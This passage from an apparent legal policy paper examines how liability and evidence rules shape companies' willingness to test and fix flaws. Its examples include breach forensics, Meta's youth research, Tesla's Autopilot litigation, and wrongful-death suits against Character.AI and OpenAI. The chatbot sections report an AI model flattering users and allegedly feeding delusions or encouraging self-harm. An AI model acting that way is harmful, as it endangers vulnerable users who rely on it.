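The best evidence of how companies respond to this risk comes from *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023). It draws on 69 interviews, held between 2020 and 2022, with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others who deal with data breaches. The interviewees included lawyers from 70 per cent of the law firms that worked with more than two major cyber insurers.

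All 23 lawyers interviewed said they did not always encourage investigators to write a final report, and about half said their standard practice was to tell them not to. One lawyer recalled getting written reports in about 75 per cent of cases before the Capital One ruling and going without them in at least 75 per cent afterwards. An investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report less than 5 per cent of the time, because a report would have to "document all the screw ups".

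Some lawyers were especially keen to keep recommendations out of writing. One described investigators who suggest nine ways to prevent another attack. If the client adopts only three, and one of the other six would have stopped the next breach, the list becomes evidence of negligence. The lawyer therefore tells investigators to leave their suggestions out of the report.

Many of the lawyers thought a spoken briefing was enough. Most of the investigators disagreed, as did several lawyers. One investigator pointed out that nobody can read out 7,000 internet addresses for a client to block. Without a written report, technical staff also lack a document to show senior managers when asking for money. Lawyers were least likely to want a report when an investigation had found very poor security, so the companies with the most to fix were the least likely to get written instructions.

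This is stronger evidence that liability slows repairs than anything on Rule 407. Mosk and Posner were guessing at what a manufacturer would do, and Chao's experiments studied jurors. Here, the people who gave the instructions said they did so to keep damaging material from plaintiffs, and several said they had changed their practice after a particular court ruling. A list of recommendations is often the last step before a repair, so suppressing it could plausibly delay the repair.

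The study does not show how many repairs companies delayed or abandoned. Interviews are a poor way to measure how common a practice is, and nobody compared later breaches at companies that did and did not receive reports. The lawyers may also have overstated the danger. Schwarcz and colleagues note that most breaches never lead to a lawsuit, and suspect that some law firms stress privilege because it keeps them in charge of the response. If so, companies are going without useful reports because they fear a legal risk that is much smaller than they think.

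The findings on security work done before a breach support Hall's prediction in *Dowling*. Such work is rarely privileged, yet most interviewees thought companies did it anyway because they valued better security more than secrecy. But some lawyers weakened the records by toning down alarming assessments, and one told a security firm to leave a terrible assessment as a draft.

Schwarcz and his co-authors propose a privilege for investigations after a breach, and possibly a rule modelled on Rule 407 for the changes that follow. In return, companies would have to disclose standard technical evidence that plaintiffs and regulators could use. The privilege would survive if the company gave its report to an insurer. This matters for AI because *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that insurers ask for a structured forensic report before they settle a major AI claim. Under current law, it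 is unclear whether giving an insurer such a report would waive any privilege it had.

### Research on young users at Meta

Social media companies study how their products affect people, and plaintiffs now use those studies against them. At a hearing in Los Angeles in October 2025, lawyers for young users displayed internal documents from four companies. According to Bloomberg Government's *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial* (2025), TikTok's documents described a "slot machine effect", and Meta's linked face-altering photo filters to worse body image. A plaintiff's lawyer told the judge that his client had suffered exactly this kind of harm.

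Meta's lawyers allegedly tried to prevent such evidence from accumulating. The District of Columbia sued Meta in 2023 over harm to teenagers, and during discovery it received four documents in which Meta researchers discussed legal advice. Meta claimed privilege and asked for them back. In *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, decided on 23 October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams said that lawyers had advised researchers to remove findings that showed Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use them. She said that one document concerned efforts to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health because of lawsuits.

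Williams ruled that Meta could not withhold the documents. She relied on the crime-fraud exception, which removes the privilege from legal advice that furthers a crime, fraud or similar misconduct. She found only probable cause to believe that this had happened, and expressly did not decide whether it had. Meta had argued that the District had not shown even probable cause. It disagreed with the ruling and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

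In September 2025 two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, made similar accusations. They told a US Senate subcommittee that the company had suppressed research on the safety of children using its virtual reality products. Meta denied it.

Judges have not agreed about the legal advice. The day after Williams's ruling, Atkins (2025), in *Meta To Face Sanctions Bid Over Alleged Atty-Advice Fraud*, reported that plaintiffs in the federal litigation in California wanted the court there to penalize Meta. In January 2026 a federal judge in that litigation found that the crime-fraud exception did not apply to certain documents about Meta's research on young users, according to Field (2026), in *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*. In July the District's highest court let Williams's order stand. It held only that she had made no "clear and indisputable"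 error, as U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Case Updates* (2026) reports, which is a long way from saying that she was right. (The Chamber had filed a brief against her ruling.)

If the researchers reported the advice accurately, the documents are direct evidence that fear of liability can limit what a company learns about harm to its users. However, they do not show that Meta would have changed its products if the studies had gone ahead. The advice may also have backfired, because a jury might forgive a company for finding that its product worried some teenagers, but the company would have a much harder time explaining a message about removing that finding.

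### Safety tests as proof of knowledge

AI developers test their models for dangerous behaviour before release, and many publish some of the results in a report on each model. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) argues that the independence of AI systems makes it harder to show that their developers could have foreseen a particular harm. A test record can provide the missing evidence. If an AI agent leaks passwords during testing and then leaks a customer's passwords after release, the developer will struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

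More specific records are stronger evidence. A published statement that a model may give harmful advice reveals little about a particular conversation, and the developer could cite it as a warning to users. A log showing that the model told a simulated patient to stop taking insulin is far more useful in court to a real patient who stopped taking it.

In its account of the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote that some expert testers had felt before release that the model's behaviour was slightly off. It released the update anyway because its other tests and a trial with users looked good. It also admitted that it had no specific test for flattery. A plaintiff could use the testers' concerns to argue that OpenAI knew of the problem, and the lack of a flattery test to argue that it should have looked harder.

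The second argument does not require a test record. Negligence depends on what a careful company should have known as well as what it did know. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, the Fifth Circuit held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert and said they had a duty to test their products. As more developers test for a danger, a plaintiff can more easily show that a developer that skipped the test departed from industry practice.

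A developer that never tests still has some legal advantage. The plaintiff has to prove that a reasonable test would have found the flaw and led to a fix, which may be difficult if the flaw appears once in a million conversations. Punitive damages are also harder to win without a record of what the developer knew.

The data breach cases suggest that courts would give pre-release tests little protection from disclosure. Schwarcz and colleagues report that the health insurer Premera tried to withhold security audits done in the two years before its 2015 breach, but the judge called them "normal business functions". A developer that tests every model before release would have trouble showing that it ran the tests because of a lawsuit. The developer might be able to protect a separate review by an expert hired only to help its lawyers judge whether the company was complying with the law.

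Courts can also order AI developers to hand over very large volumes of records. In January 2026, a federal judge in New York upheld an order requiring OpenAI to give copyright plaintiffs 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. The order covered users' conversations rather than safety tests, but test logs would raise fewer concerns about users' privacy.

Developers may have a better argument for withholding risk assessments that the law requires. Hall suggested in *Dowling* that it could be unfair to make a company hand over damaging assessments that the government had forced it to write. She gave this as a reason for refusing to protect voluntary reviews, so a developer that tests more than the law requires might get less protection for the extra tests.

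Lawyers who handle data breaches often ask for a spoken report instead of a written one. This would be harder to do in AI, because a safety test may run thousands of prompts automatically and store every answer. A lawyer can discourage engineers from writing a summary, but the stored answers remain, and engineers need them to check whether a fix works. If the company deletes them when it already expects a lawsuit, a court may penalize it for destroying evidence.

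### A flaw found before release

Suppose a chatbot sometimes tells users in long conversations to stop taking prescribed medicine, which would injure 20 of them. The figures here are invented. A test that would reveal the flaw costs $1 million, and a fix that would prevent 18 of the injuries costs $3 million. If the developer never tests, each injured user has a 20 per cent chance of winning $2 million. If records show that the developer found the flaw and released the chatbot anyway, the chance rises to 40 per cent, and punitive damages raise the average award to $6 million.

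If the developer makes the fix, the two people injured despite it have a 30 per cent chance of winning, because the test shows that the developer knew of the danger. Rule 407 does not exclude evidence of this fix, because the developer made it before anyone was hurt.

| | Test and fix | Test, document and release | Never test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of test and fix | $4 million | $1 million | $0 |
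| People injured | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| Expected damages | 2 × 0.3 × $2 million = $1.2 million | 20 × 0.4 × $6 million = $48 million | 20 × 0.2 × $2 million = $8 million |
| Total | $5.2 million | $49 million | $8 million |

Once the developer has found the flaw, the record gives it a strong reason to fix it. But when it decides whether to test, it does not know whether the flaw exists. If the chance is 10 per cent, testing and fixing costs the developer an average of $1.42 million ($1 million for the test and a tenth of the other $4.2 million). Not testing costs it an average of $0.8 million, so it saves money by skipping the test. If each injury does $2 million of harm, not testing causes an average of $4 million of harm, far more than the test and any fix would cost.

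The test record accounts for very little of this problem. If it did not help the two remaining plaintiffs, and their chance of winning stayed at 20 per cent, the average cost of testing and fixing would fall only to $1.38 million. The developer avoids the test mainly because people injured by an untested chatbot seldom win. If courts treated the failure to test as negligent, and this raised those people's chance of winning to 40 per cent, not testing would cost an average of $1.6 million, more than testing and fixing the flaw.

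Suppose instead that the fix would cost $30 million because the developer would have to retrain the model and delay its release. If the flaw exists, testing and fixing would then cost $32.2 million. Releasing the chatbot with a documented flaw would still cost $49 million, and never testing would still cost $8 million. The developer would fix the flaw if it knew about it, but never testing costs it the least, so it has a financial reason not to find out, even though the fix would prevent $36 million of harm.

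A privilege that kept the test completely secret would remove that reason, but also the pressure to act on the result. The developer could test the chatbot, find the flaw and release it anyway for $9 million.

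## Software updates in court: Tesla's Autopilot, 2019 to 2026

Tesla can change the software in cars it has already sold, much as the developer of a hosted chatbot can change its model. In December 2023 it updated Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, to correct it, more than four years after a fatal crash in Florida. When a lawsuit over the crash came to trial in 2025, the judge had to decide what jurors could hear about that correction, Tesla's other updates and the changes Tesla had not made.

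### The crash and the recall

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot on. The system would have held the car to 45 miles an hour, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

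According to the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) by Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, the car had detected the stop sign, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it neither sounded a warning nor braked. McGee admitted that he had not been looking and that driving safely was his responsibility. In the three months he had owned the car, he had collected 23 "strikeouts", which cut off Autopilot for inattentive driving. He often got it back by pulling over, shifting into park and setting off again. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict his access.

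NHTSA, the federal car safety regulator, investigated Autopilot and concluded that its controls did not do enough to keep drivers attentive. In response, Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States. The remedy was an over-the-air update that, among other changes, made the cars alert drivers more often. Mary Cummings, an expert witness for the plaintiffs, thought the update would probably have prevented the Key Largo crash, because it would probably have suspended McGee from using Autopilot that day. The update did not restrict Autopilot to the kinds of road Tesla had designed it for. NHTSA opened a second investigation into whether the update was adequate, and noted 20 crashes since the recall.

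Benavides's estate and Angulo brought four claims against Tesla. In June 2025 Bloom dismissed the claims of manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation, but let the claims of defective design and failure to warn go to trial. Since 1997, Rule 407 has covered both kinds of surviving claim, so Tesla could invoke it.

### What the jury could hear

Before the trial, Tesla asked Bloom to exclude the recall and every other change it had made to Autopilot since the crash. The plaintiffs accepted that the recall might be a subsequent remedial measure, but they wanted to use it under the feasibility exception. Bloom let them in her *Omnibus Order on Parties' Motions in Limine* of 30 June 2025, two weeks before the trial. She found feasibility "plainly in dispute" because Tesla called Autopilot state-of-the-art, and the plaintiffs could answer by showing that Tesla could have fixed the alleged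 problems at the time.

She was stricter about the other updates, and ruled that the plaintiffs could not use them to prove Tesla's culpability.

Rule 407 did not keep out evidence of changes Tesla had failed to make, because leaving a flaw alone is not a remedial measure. Bloom allowed the plaintiffs to seek punitive damages using evidence that Tesla knew of a defect and did not correct it, if the earlier crashes that had alerted Tesla were similar enough to this one. She added in a footnote that such evidence had to concern harm to these plaintiffs. That seems to favour evidence of delay before April 2019, since nothing Tesla failed to do in 2021 could have injured Benavides or Angulo. If so, a company that leaves a flaw in place after one injury would face such evidence mainly in a lawsuit over the next injury.

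Two weeks later, in her *Order on Admissibility of Other Accidents* (2025), Bloom admitted three crashes that she found similar enough, all from the three years before Benavides died: the Brown crash of 2016, one in Kanagawa, Japan, and one that killed a Florida driver, Jeremy Banner, a few months before Benavides's death. One driver had been watching a film and another had been asleep. Tesla objected that, unlike McGee, none of them had been pressing the accelerator or holding the wheel. Bloom replied that all had been distracted despite Tesla's monitoring, and that the differences affected only how much weight the jury should give the crashes. She excluded all other crashes because the plaintiffs had not shown that they were similar.

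A chatbot developer could expect the same kind of argument over earlier complaints. If three users had complained that its model told them to stop taking their medicine, and the model then told a fourth user to ignore chest pain, the fourth would argue that the developer already knew the model gave dangerous medical advice. The developer would argue that these were different flaws. Under Bloom's approach, the fourth user would have a good chance of getting the earlier complaints before a jury.

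The plaintiffs also wanted to use a National Transportation Safety Board report on the Brown crash. The Board had urged six carmakers, including Tesla, to limit driver assistance to the conditions they had designed it for, and Tesla did not respond. Bloom had cited that advice in June when she let the plaintiffs seek punitive damages. But her *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Reconsideration* (2025) held that the law keeping the Board's reports out of damages suits also covers its reports on other accidents, so the jurors could not see the warning that had helped get the punitive claim to them.

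### The footnote about feasibility

Another footnote in the June order casts doubt on the decision to admit the recall. In it, Bloom wrote that Tesla "does not dispute the feasibility of the subsequent change", meaning the over-the-air update. She called the question "largely moot" but did not withdraw her ruling. If nobody disputed feasibility, the exception did not apply, and Bloom had given no other reason to admit the recall.

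The best defence of Bloom's ruling is that Tesla conceded too little. By 2025 the update was already running in Tesla's cars, so nobody could deny that it was feasible. But the trial concerned what Tesla could have done before April 2019, and Florida law judges a design by what was known and possible when the company made the product. If Tesla planned to argue that nobody could have built a safer system in 2019, feasibility was still in dispute. The recall was relevant to that dispute because an update that works in older cars shows that their hardware did not prevent a safer system.

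However, Tesla has the better argument on the order as written. A carmaker can call its system "state-of-the-art", meaning as good as any on the market, and still accept that it could have added more alerts. If using that phrase is enough to trigger the exception, technology companies will lose much of Rule 407's protection as soon as they defend their designs. Bloom could have asked Tesla to concede that more frequent alerts were possible in early 2019, and excluded evidence of the recall if Tesla agreed.

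The ruling's effect is unclear. It allowed the plaintiffs' lawyers to offer the recall as evidence, but we don't know how much weight the jurors gave it. Bloom had already found enough evidence for a punitive claim "even ignoring the 2023 Recall".

### The Banner case

Another Florida court had already rejected a punitive claim over Autopilot. Jeremy Banner switched on Autopilot in his Model 3 about ten seconds before a truck crossed his path in Palm Beach County. The car went under the trailer without braking, killing him. His estate sued for negligence and strict liability, and cited eight similar incidents.

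In 2023 a trial judge, Reid Scott, allowed the estate to seek punitive damages as well. Part of his reasoning was that Tesla had known of the risk of collisions with crossing traffic and had not modified its technology. He also cited poor warnings, misleading advertising, Tesla's failure to restrict Autopilot to highways without cross traffic, and its use of the steering wheel instead of a camera to check drivers' attention.

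A state appeals court reversed him in February 2025. Judge Kuntz (2025) wrote in *Tesla, Inc., A/K/A Tesla Florida, Inc. v. Kim Banner* that Florida allows punitive damages against a carmaker only for recklessness equivalent to manslaughter. He found no evidence that Tesla knew, or should have known, that Autopilot was likely to cause death or great injury. The system met industry and regulatory standards, and Tesla had repeatedly warned drivers not to misuse it. He also ruled that the estate could not hold Tesla responsible for leaving out technology that "did not exist" and that Tesla had never advertised. The decision concerned only punitive damages, so the estate could still pursue its other claims.

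Four months later Bloom declined to follow Kuntz. She pointed out that Banner's estate had only been asking to add a claim, whereas the plaintiffs before her had gathered much more evidence. They could show that Tesla knew of the danger and could have fixed it, and that other manufacturers had been able to avoid it. She then let jurors hear about Banner's crash as evidence that Tesla had been warned, so the crash could help support punitive damages in this case even though it could not support them in Banner's.

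Together, the two decisions put a defendant in a difficult position. If it concedes that a fix was feasible in order to keep evidence of a later fix from the jury, a plaintiff seeking punitive damages will use the concession to argue that the company chose not to use a remedy it had. If it says the fix was impossible, it can rely on Kuntz's point about technology that did not exist, but the jury may then hear about the later fix.

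### The verdict and the appeal

On 1 August 2025 the jury found Tesla liable. It put 67 per cent of the blame on McGee and 33 per cent on Tesla, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025). It awarded $59 million in compensation to Benavides's parents and $70 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla owed 33 per cent of the compensation, or $42.57 million, and all of the punitive damages. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million.

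Tesla asked Bloom to throw out the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the award. She refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026)). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. In August the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending, and the court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

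One dispute on appeal is how to apply Florida's cap on punitive damages, which is generally three times compensatory damages. Bloom started from the full $129 million, which would permit $387 million. The Chamber, a business lobby that filed a brief supporting Tesla, argues for starting from Tesla's share alone, which would permit $127.71 million. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to apply the cap if it does not overturn the verdict, according to *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 快科技.

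The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) also relies on *Banner* to argue that Tesla should pay no punitive damages. More broadly, the Chamber warns that companies will leave out a safety technology if including it obliges them to add several others. The plaintiffs said that the Model S, because it had Autopilot, should also have had a limit on where drivers could use Autopilot, a camera to monitor them, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The Chamber also points out that extra automatic braking can make a car stop for hazards that aren't there.

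This is a fair objection to holding a company liable for every feature it might have added, especially in a field where new features soon seem standard. It is less convincing when applied to more frequent alerts, which Tesla later added to cars already on the road. Florida's legislature also considered a bill that would have limited the liability of companies that make driver-assistance systems and allowed punitive damages only in narrow circumstances. The bill died in committee in March 2026, as Electrek reported, but its sponsor can introduce it again.

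### The price of leaving a flaw

How strongly punitive damages encourage a company to fix a known flaw depends on the appeal. With the first section's invented figures (Δ = 0.1 and *p* = 0.2), a fix that costs nothing saves the company money only if fewer than two people have already been hurt for every injury it would prevent. The table shows how that limit would change if every future plaintiff who won received punitive damages in the same proportion as in *Benavides*.

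| Result of the appeal | Punitive damages | Tesla's total bill | Most people already hurt, per injury prevented, for a free fix to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment stands | $200 million | $242.6 million | 11.4 |
| Punitive damages cut to three times Tesla's share | $127.7 million | $170.3 million | 8 |
| Punitive damages cut to equal Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $85.1 million | 4 |
| No punitive damages | $0 | $42.6 million | 2 |

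Even the largest of these awards would not make the fix worth the money in the first section's example of a flaw found late, where 40 people had been hurt for every injury the fix would prevent. The table also assumes that people already hurt cannot win punitive damages. If they can, and the fix helps them win, the limit falls back towards two. Tesla was in roughly that position in December 2023, when it sent out the update while Benavides's estate and Angulo were suing it.

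The lawsuits did not stop Tesla from updating Autopilot. They may have delayed the update, but the plaintiffs explained the delay differently, accusing Tesla of leaving the problems unfixed so that its cars could collect more data and it could make more money. NHTSA's findings are the most obvious reason for the update's timing, and a chatbot developer may not face similar pressure from a regulator.

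The $200 million is also an imperfect measure of how heavily juries penalize inaction, because this jury may have been punishing Tesla for exaggeration as much as for delay. The evidence Bloom admitted included promotional videos and public statements by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, about what the cars could do. In an earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School Faculty Blog's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* (2025).

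*Benavides* and *Banner* involve one company, one product and two crashes in the same state, a few months apart. Most similar suits end without a verdict. In September 2026, for example, Tesla settled a case about a Model S that hit a parked fire engine in California with Autopilot on, killing the driver. The terms are confidential, according to *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Tesla may be settling the cases with the most damaging evidence, which would make the few that reach a jury atypical. To learn whether liability speeds up or slows down updates, researchers would need to compare several companies that discovered similar flaws, including companies that nobody sued.

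## Chatbots changed while lawsuits were pending, 2024 to 2026

Character.AI and OpenAI kept changing their chatbots while families sued them over deaths. Most of the changes are public and dated, so readers can compare their timing with that of the lawsuits and other pressures on each company.

### Character.AI and its teenage users

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company in federal court on 22 October 2024. In a memorandum published with San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), her lawyers call her suit the country's first wrongful death suit against an AI company.

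Character.AI announced changes the same day. It said it had altered its models so they were less likely to give users under 18 sensitive or suggestive answers. It also added a notice after an hour of use and a clearer reminder that the character was not a real person. On 9 December two Texas families sued, and three days later the company announced a separate model for teenagers and promised parental controls. In March 2025 it began offering parents a weekly email about their child's use.

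In May 2025 the Florida judge let most of Garcia's case continue. Character.AI had argued that its chatbot was a service, but the judge treated it as a product because Garcia objected to specific design features, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

The biggest change came on 29 October 2025, when Character.AI said it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots by 25 November. It gave news reports and questions from regulators as its reasons. The company was unlikely to credit the lawsuits against it, but it did face other pressures. The Federal Trade Commission had begun asking chatbot companies about children in September, and two senators had introduced a bill to ban companion chatbots for minors the day before the announcement. Disney had also sent the company a letter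 in September telling it to stop using Disney characters. The letter cited a report that Character.AI's chatbots engaged in "grooming and sexual exploitation", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025).

In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had rehired Character.AI's founders, agreed in principle to settle several of the suits (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). As a result, no jury had to consider the changes. If Garcia's case had gone to trial, Rule 407 would have barred her from using any of them to prove fault, because they all came after her son's death.

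In October 2026 Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). In its filing, the company blamed high development costs and listed more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. So it is unclear how much the lawsuits contributed to the bankruptcy.

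Disney has offered $20 million to license Character.AI's technology. *Disney Wants Character.AI's Tech Without Its Lawsuits* (Park, 2026) repeats a Wired report that Disney asked for the bankruptcy so that it could get the company's safety tools without its legal problems. If the report is right, Disney will get filters that Character.AI developed while families were suing it, and anyone with an unpaid claim will have to share what is left with the other creditors.

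### OpenAI, from the rollback to the end of GPT-4o

User complaints led OpenAI to roll back its flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, before anyone had sued the company over a user's death.

On 26 August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide on 11 April, filed the first such suit. Their complaint, *Matthew Raine and Maria Raine v. OpenAI, Inc*, alleges defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. The April rollback would not help them much, because OpenAI released the flattering update two weeks after Adam died, and the rollback restored something close to the version he had been using.

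On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote in a blog post that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. This admission was damaging because the company was accused of failing a boy who had talked to its chatbot for months. A week later OpenAI promised parental controls, which it released on 29 September. Parents could link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT was unavailable, and receive an alert if the system detected signs of acute distress.

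OpenAI published measurements of its progress in October 2025. It had tested its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The updated GPT-5 gave acceptable answers 91 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for the previous version, so the share of unacceptable answers fell from 23 to 9 per cent. Publishing the comparison let outsiders see how large the improvement was, but it also gave the failure rate of the older version. (OpenAI had chosen hard conversations, so neither figure shows how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use.)

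OpenAI took longer to withdraw GPT-4o, the model that features in many of the lawsuits. It removed the model from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, but restored it for paying customers within days because users attached to it objected strongly. It withdrew the model from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. This is the one clear case of a delayed fix in the public record, and customers' objections caused the delay.

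In an amended complaint filed in October 2025, the Raines also allege that OpenAI twice relaxed its instructions to ChatGPT about suicide in the year before Adam died. If they can prove this, the earlier instructions would show that a stricter chatbot was possible. Rule 407 would not exclude those instructions as evidence, because OpenAI adopted them before the injury.

Critics say the later safeguards still fall short. In October 2026 the nonprofit Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" and found that it did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation campaigns for a legal duty of care towards children, and argues that companies can quietly abandon safeguards they adopted voluntarily.

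### The lawsuits by December 2026

In November 2025 seven more plaintiffs sued OpenAI in California and asked the courts to handle their cases together with the Raines'. Five of these eight cases concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). OpenAI supported the request, but the Raines opposed it. By 3 February 2026 the group had grown to twelve cases. That day Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request, recommended San Francisco as the site, and paused all twelve until a judge was assigned to run them. During the pause, neither side could file motions over discovery.

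A Canadian mother later sued OpenAI over her daughter's suicide, according to Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*. In October the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, sued in San Francisco. His father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, 2026) that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had led the boy to believe a person of his character was bound to suffer. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, expects the case to join the coordinated proceeding, along with two others it filed that week for people who say ChatGPT gave them psychosis. No case over a chatbot death appears to have reached a verdict by early December 2026.

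On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They use the same lawyers, and their complaints share long passages. Florida had sued in June, so courts in nine states may consider many of the same claims, as Bernard and Hendrix point out. The states object to the age ratings of 12+ and 13+ that OpenAI claimed for its app, and say users can easily get around some of its guardrails. Montana adds a privacy claim over children's data, and Iowa adds a count over the testing of autonomous agents.

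In a suit about false claims, either side might use a later fix as evidence. If OpenAI called ChatGPT safe in the spring and added safeguards in the autumn, a state could argue that the safeguards prove the earlier claim false. OpenAI might answer that a false claim is "culpable conduct", which Rule 407 does not allow a later fix to prove. But OpenAI might also want the jury to hear about the safeguards, to show good faith or to argue that a court order is unnecessary, and Rule 407 does not stop a defendant from presenting its own improvements.

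### Hurt in April, fixed in June, hurt in August

Suppose a chatbot's bad medical advice injures A in April. The developer adds a filter in June, but the filter misses some cases, and similar advice injures B in August. The exclusion can apply only in A's case, because A was hurt before the filter existed, and in California it covers only part of that case.

| | A, hurt before the fix | B, hurt after the fix |
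|---|---|---|
| Negligence claim in a California court | Jurors may not treat the fix as proof of carelessness | The exclusion does not apply |
| Strict liability claim in a California court | Jurors may treat the fix as proof of a defect | The exclusion does not apply |
| Either claim in a federal court | Jurors may not treat the fix as proof of carelessness or a defect | The exclusion does not apply |

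The first two rows follow from *Ault*, the gear box case. If A pleads both claims, as the Raines have, A can be compensated in full by winning either one. So in practice, California's exclusion mostly protects the developer against punitive damages, which require proof of malice, oppression or fraud.

B can use the filter to show that the developer knew of the problem by June, and can argue that the developer did too little. The developer will answer that it acted within two months. If it had done nothing, B could show that it knew of A's injury and ignored it, which would usually be worse for the developer. The prospect of B's lawsuit therefore gives the developer a reason to add the filter, even though no rule prevents B from using it as evidence.

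A developer that updates its chatbot often will have many people in both A's and B's positions. Someone hurt by ChatGPT in December 2025 could tell a jury about the parental controls released that September. In a negligence claim, however, that person could not use the withdrawal of GPT-4o in February 2026 to prove fault. Coordinating the cases could make these differences harder to manage. In their memorandum, the plaintiffs ask for unified management of trials as well as pretrial stages. If one jury heard A's and B's cases together, it would have to consider the June filter for all of B's claims but only some of A's. Chao's mock jurors struggled to obey such limits even with one plaintiff.

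The split between state and federal courts already affects the ChatGPT cases. A man killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had fed his delusions. The mother's estate is suing OpenAI in state court, in one of the twelve coordinated cases. A related suit is in federal court, where Judge Richard Seeborg declined to pause it, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). If both cases reach trial, only the state jury would be allowed to treat OpenAI's later safeguards as proof of a defect.

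All this assumes that ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI calls it a "software-based service" in its San Francisco filings, according to National Law Review. If the judge agrees, the strict liability claims will probably fail, leaving A with only a negligence claim, in which the fix does not prove fault.

Uncertainty about whether a court will treat a chatbot as a product lowers the expected cost of a fix. In the first section's hypothetical case of a flaw found late, the fix added $40 million to the developer's expected bill. If a California judge is 60 per cent likely to treat the chatbot as a product, and jurors follow the instruction to ignore the fix when deciding negligence, that figure falls to $24 million. But if the judge treated the chatbot as a service, future claims would be harder to win, so the developer would save less by preventing them.

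Evidence of a later fix may be especially valuable to people suing over AI. Plaintiffs in design cases often have to describe a safer alternative. National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying nobody knows at a precise level why a generative AI system makes the choices it does. A plaintiff who can't point to the faulty part of a model will struggle to say how the developer should have designed it. A later version that handles the same conversation properly shows that a safer design was possible, without anyone having to explain how it works.

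### What the social media trials add

The lawsuits over social media and teenagers have gone further than those over chatbots. In the first Los Angeles trial, a 20-year-old woman known in court papers as K.G.M. said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. Snap and TikTok settled with her before the trial. In March 2026 the jury found Meta and Google negligent and set damages at $6 million. On 9 June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl denied the companies a new trial, according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). She rejected their argument that their design choices were covered by Section 230, a federal law that generally protects platforms from liability for what users post. Google said it would appeal, and Meta said it expected a higher court to overturn the ruling.

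Meta had changed Instagram considerably by the time of the trial. It had closed all third-party augmented reality filters in January 2025, and the effect of cosmetic filters on body image came up in court, according to PBS's *Instagram chief says he does not believe people can get clinically addicted*. Fox Business' *Judge blocks Meta from introducing 'exaggerated' claims in social media trial* reports that Meta also announced new child safety alerts during the trial. Meta evidently did not think it was too risky to improve its product mid-trial, perhaps because it wanted to look responsible.

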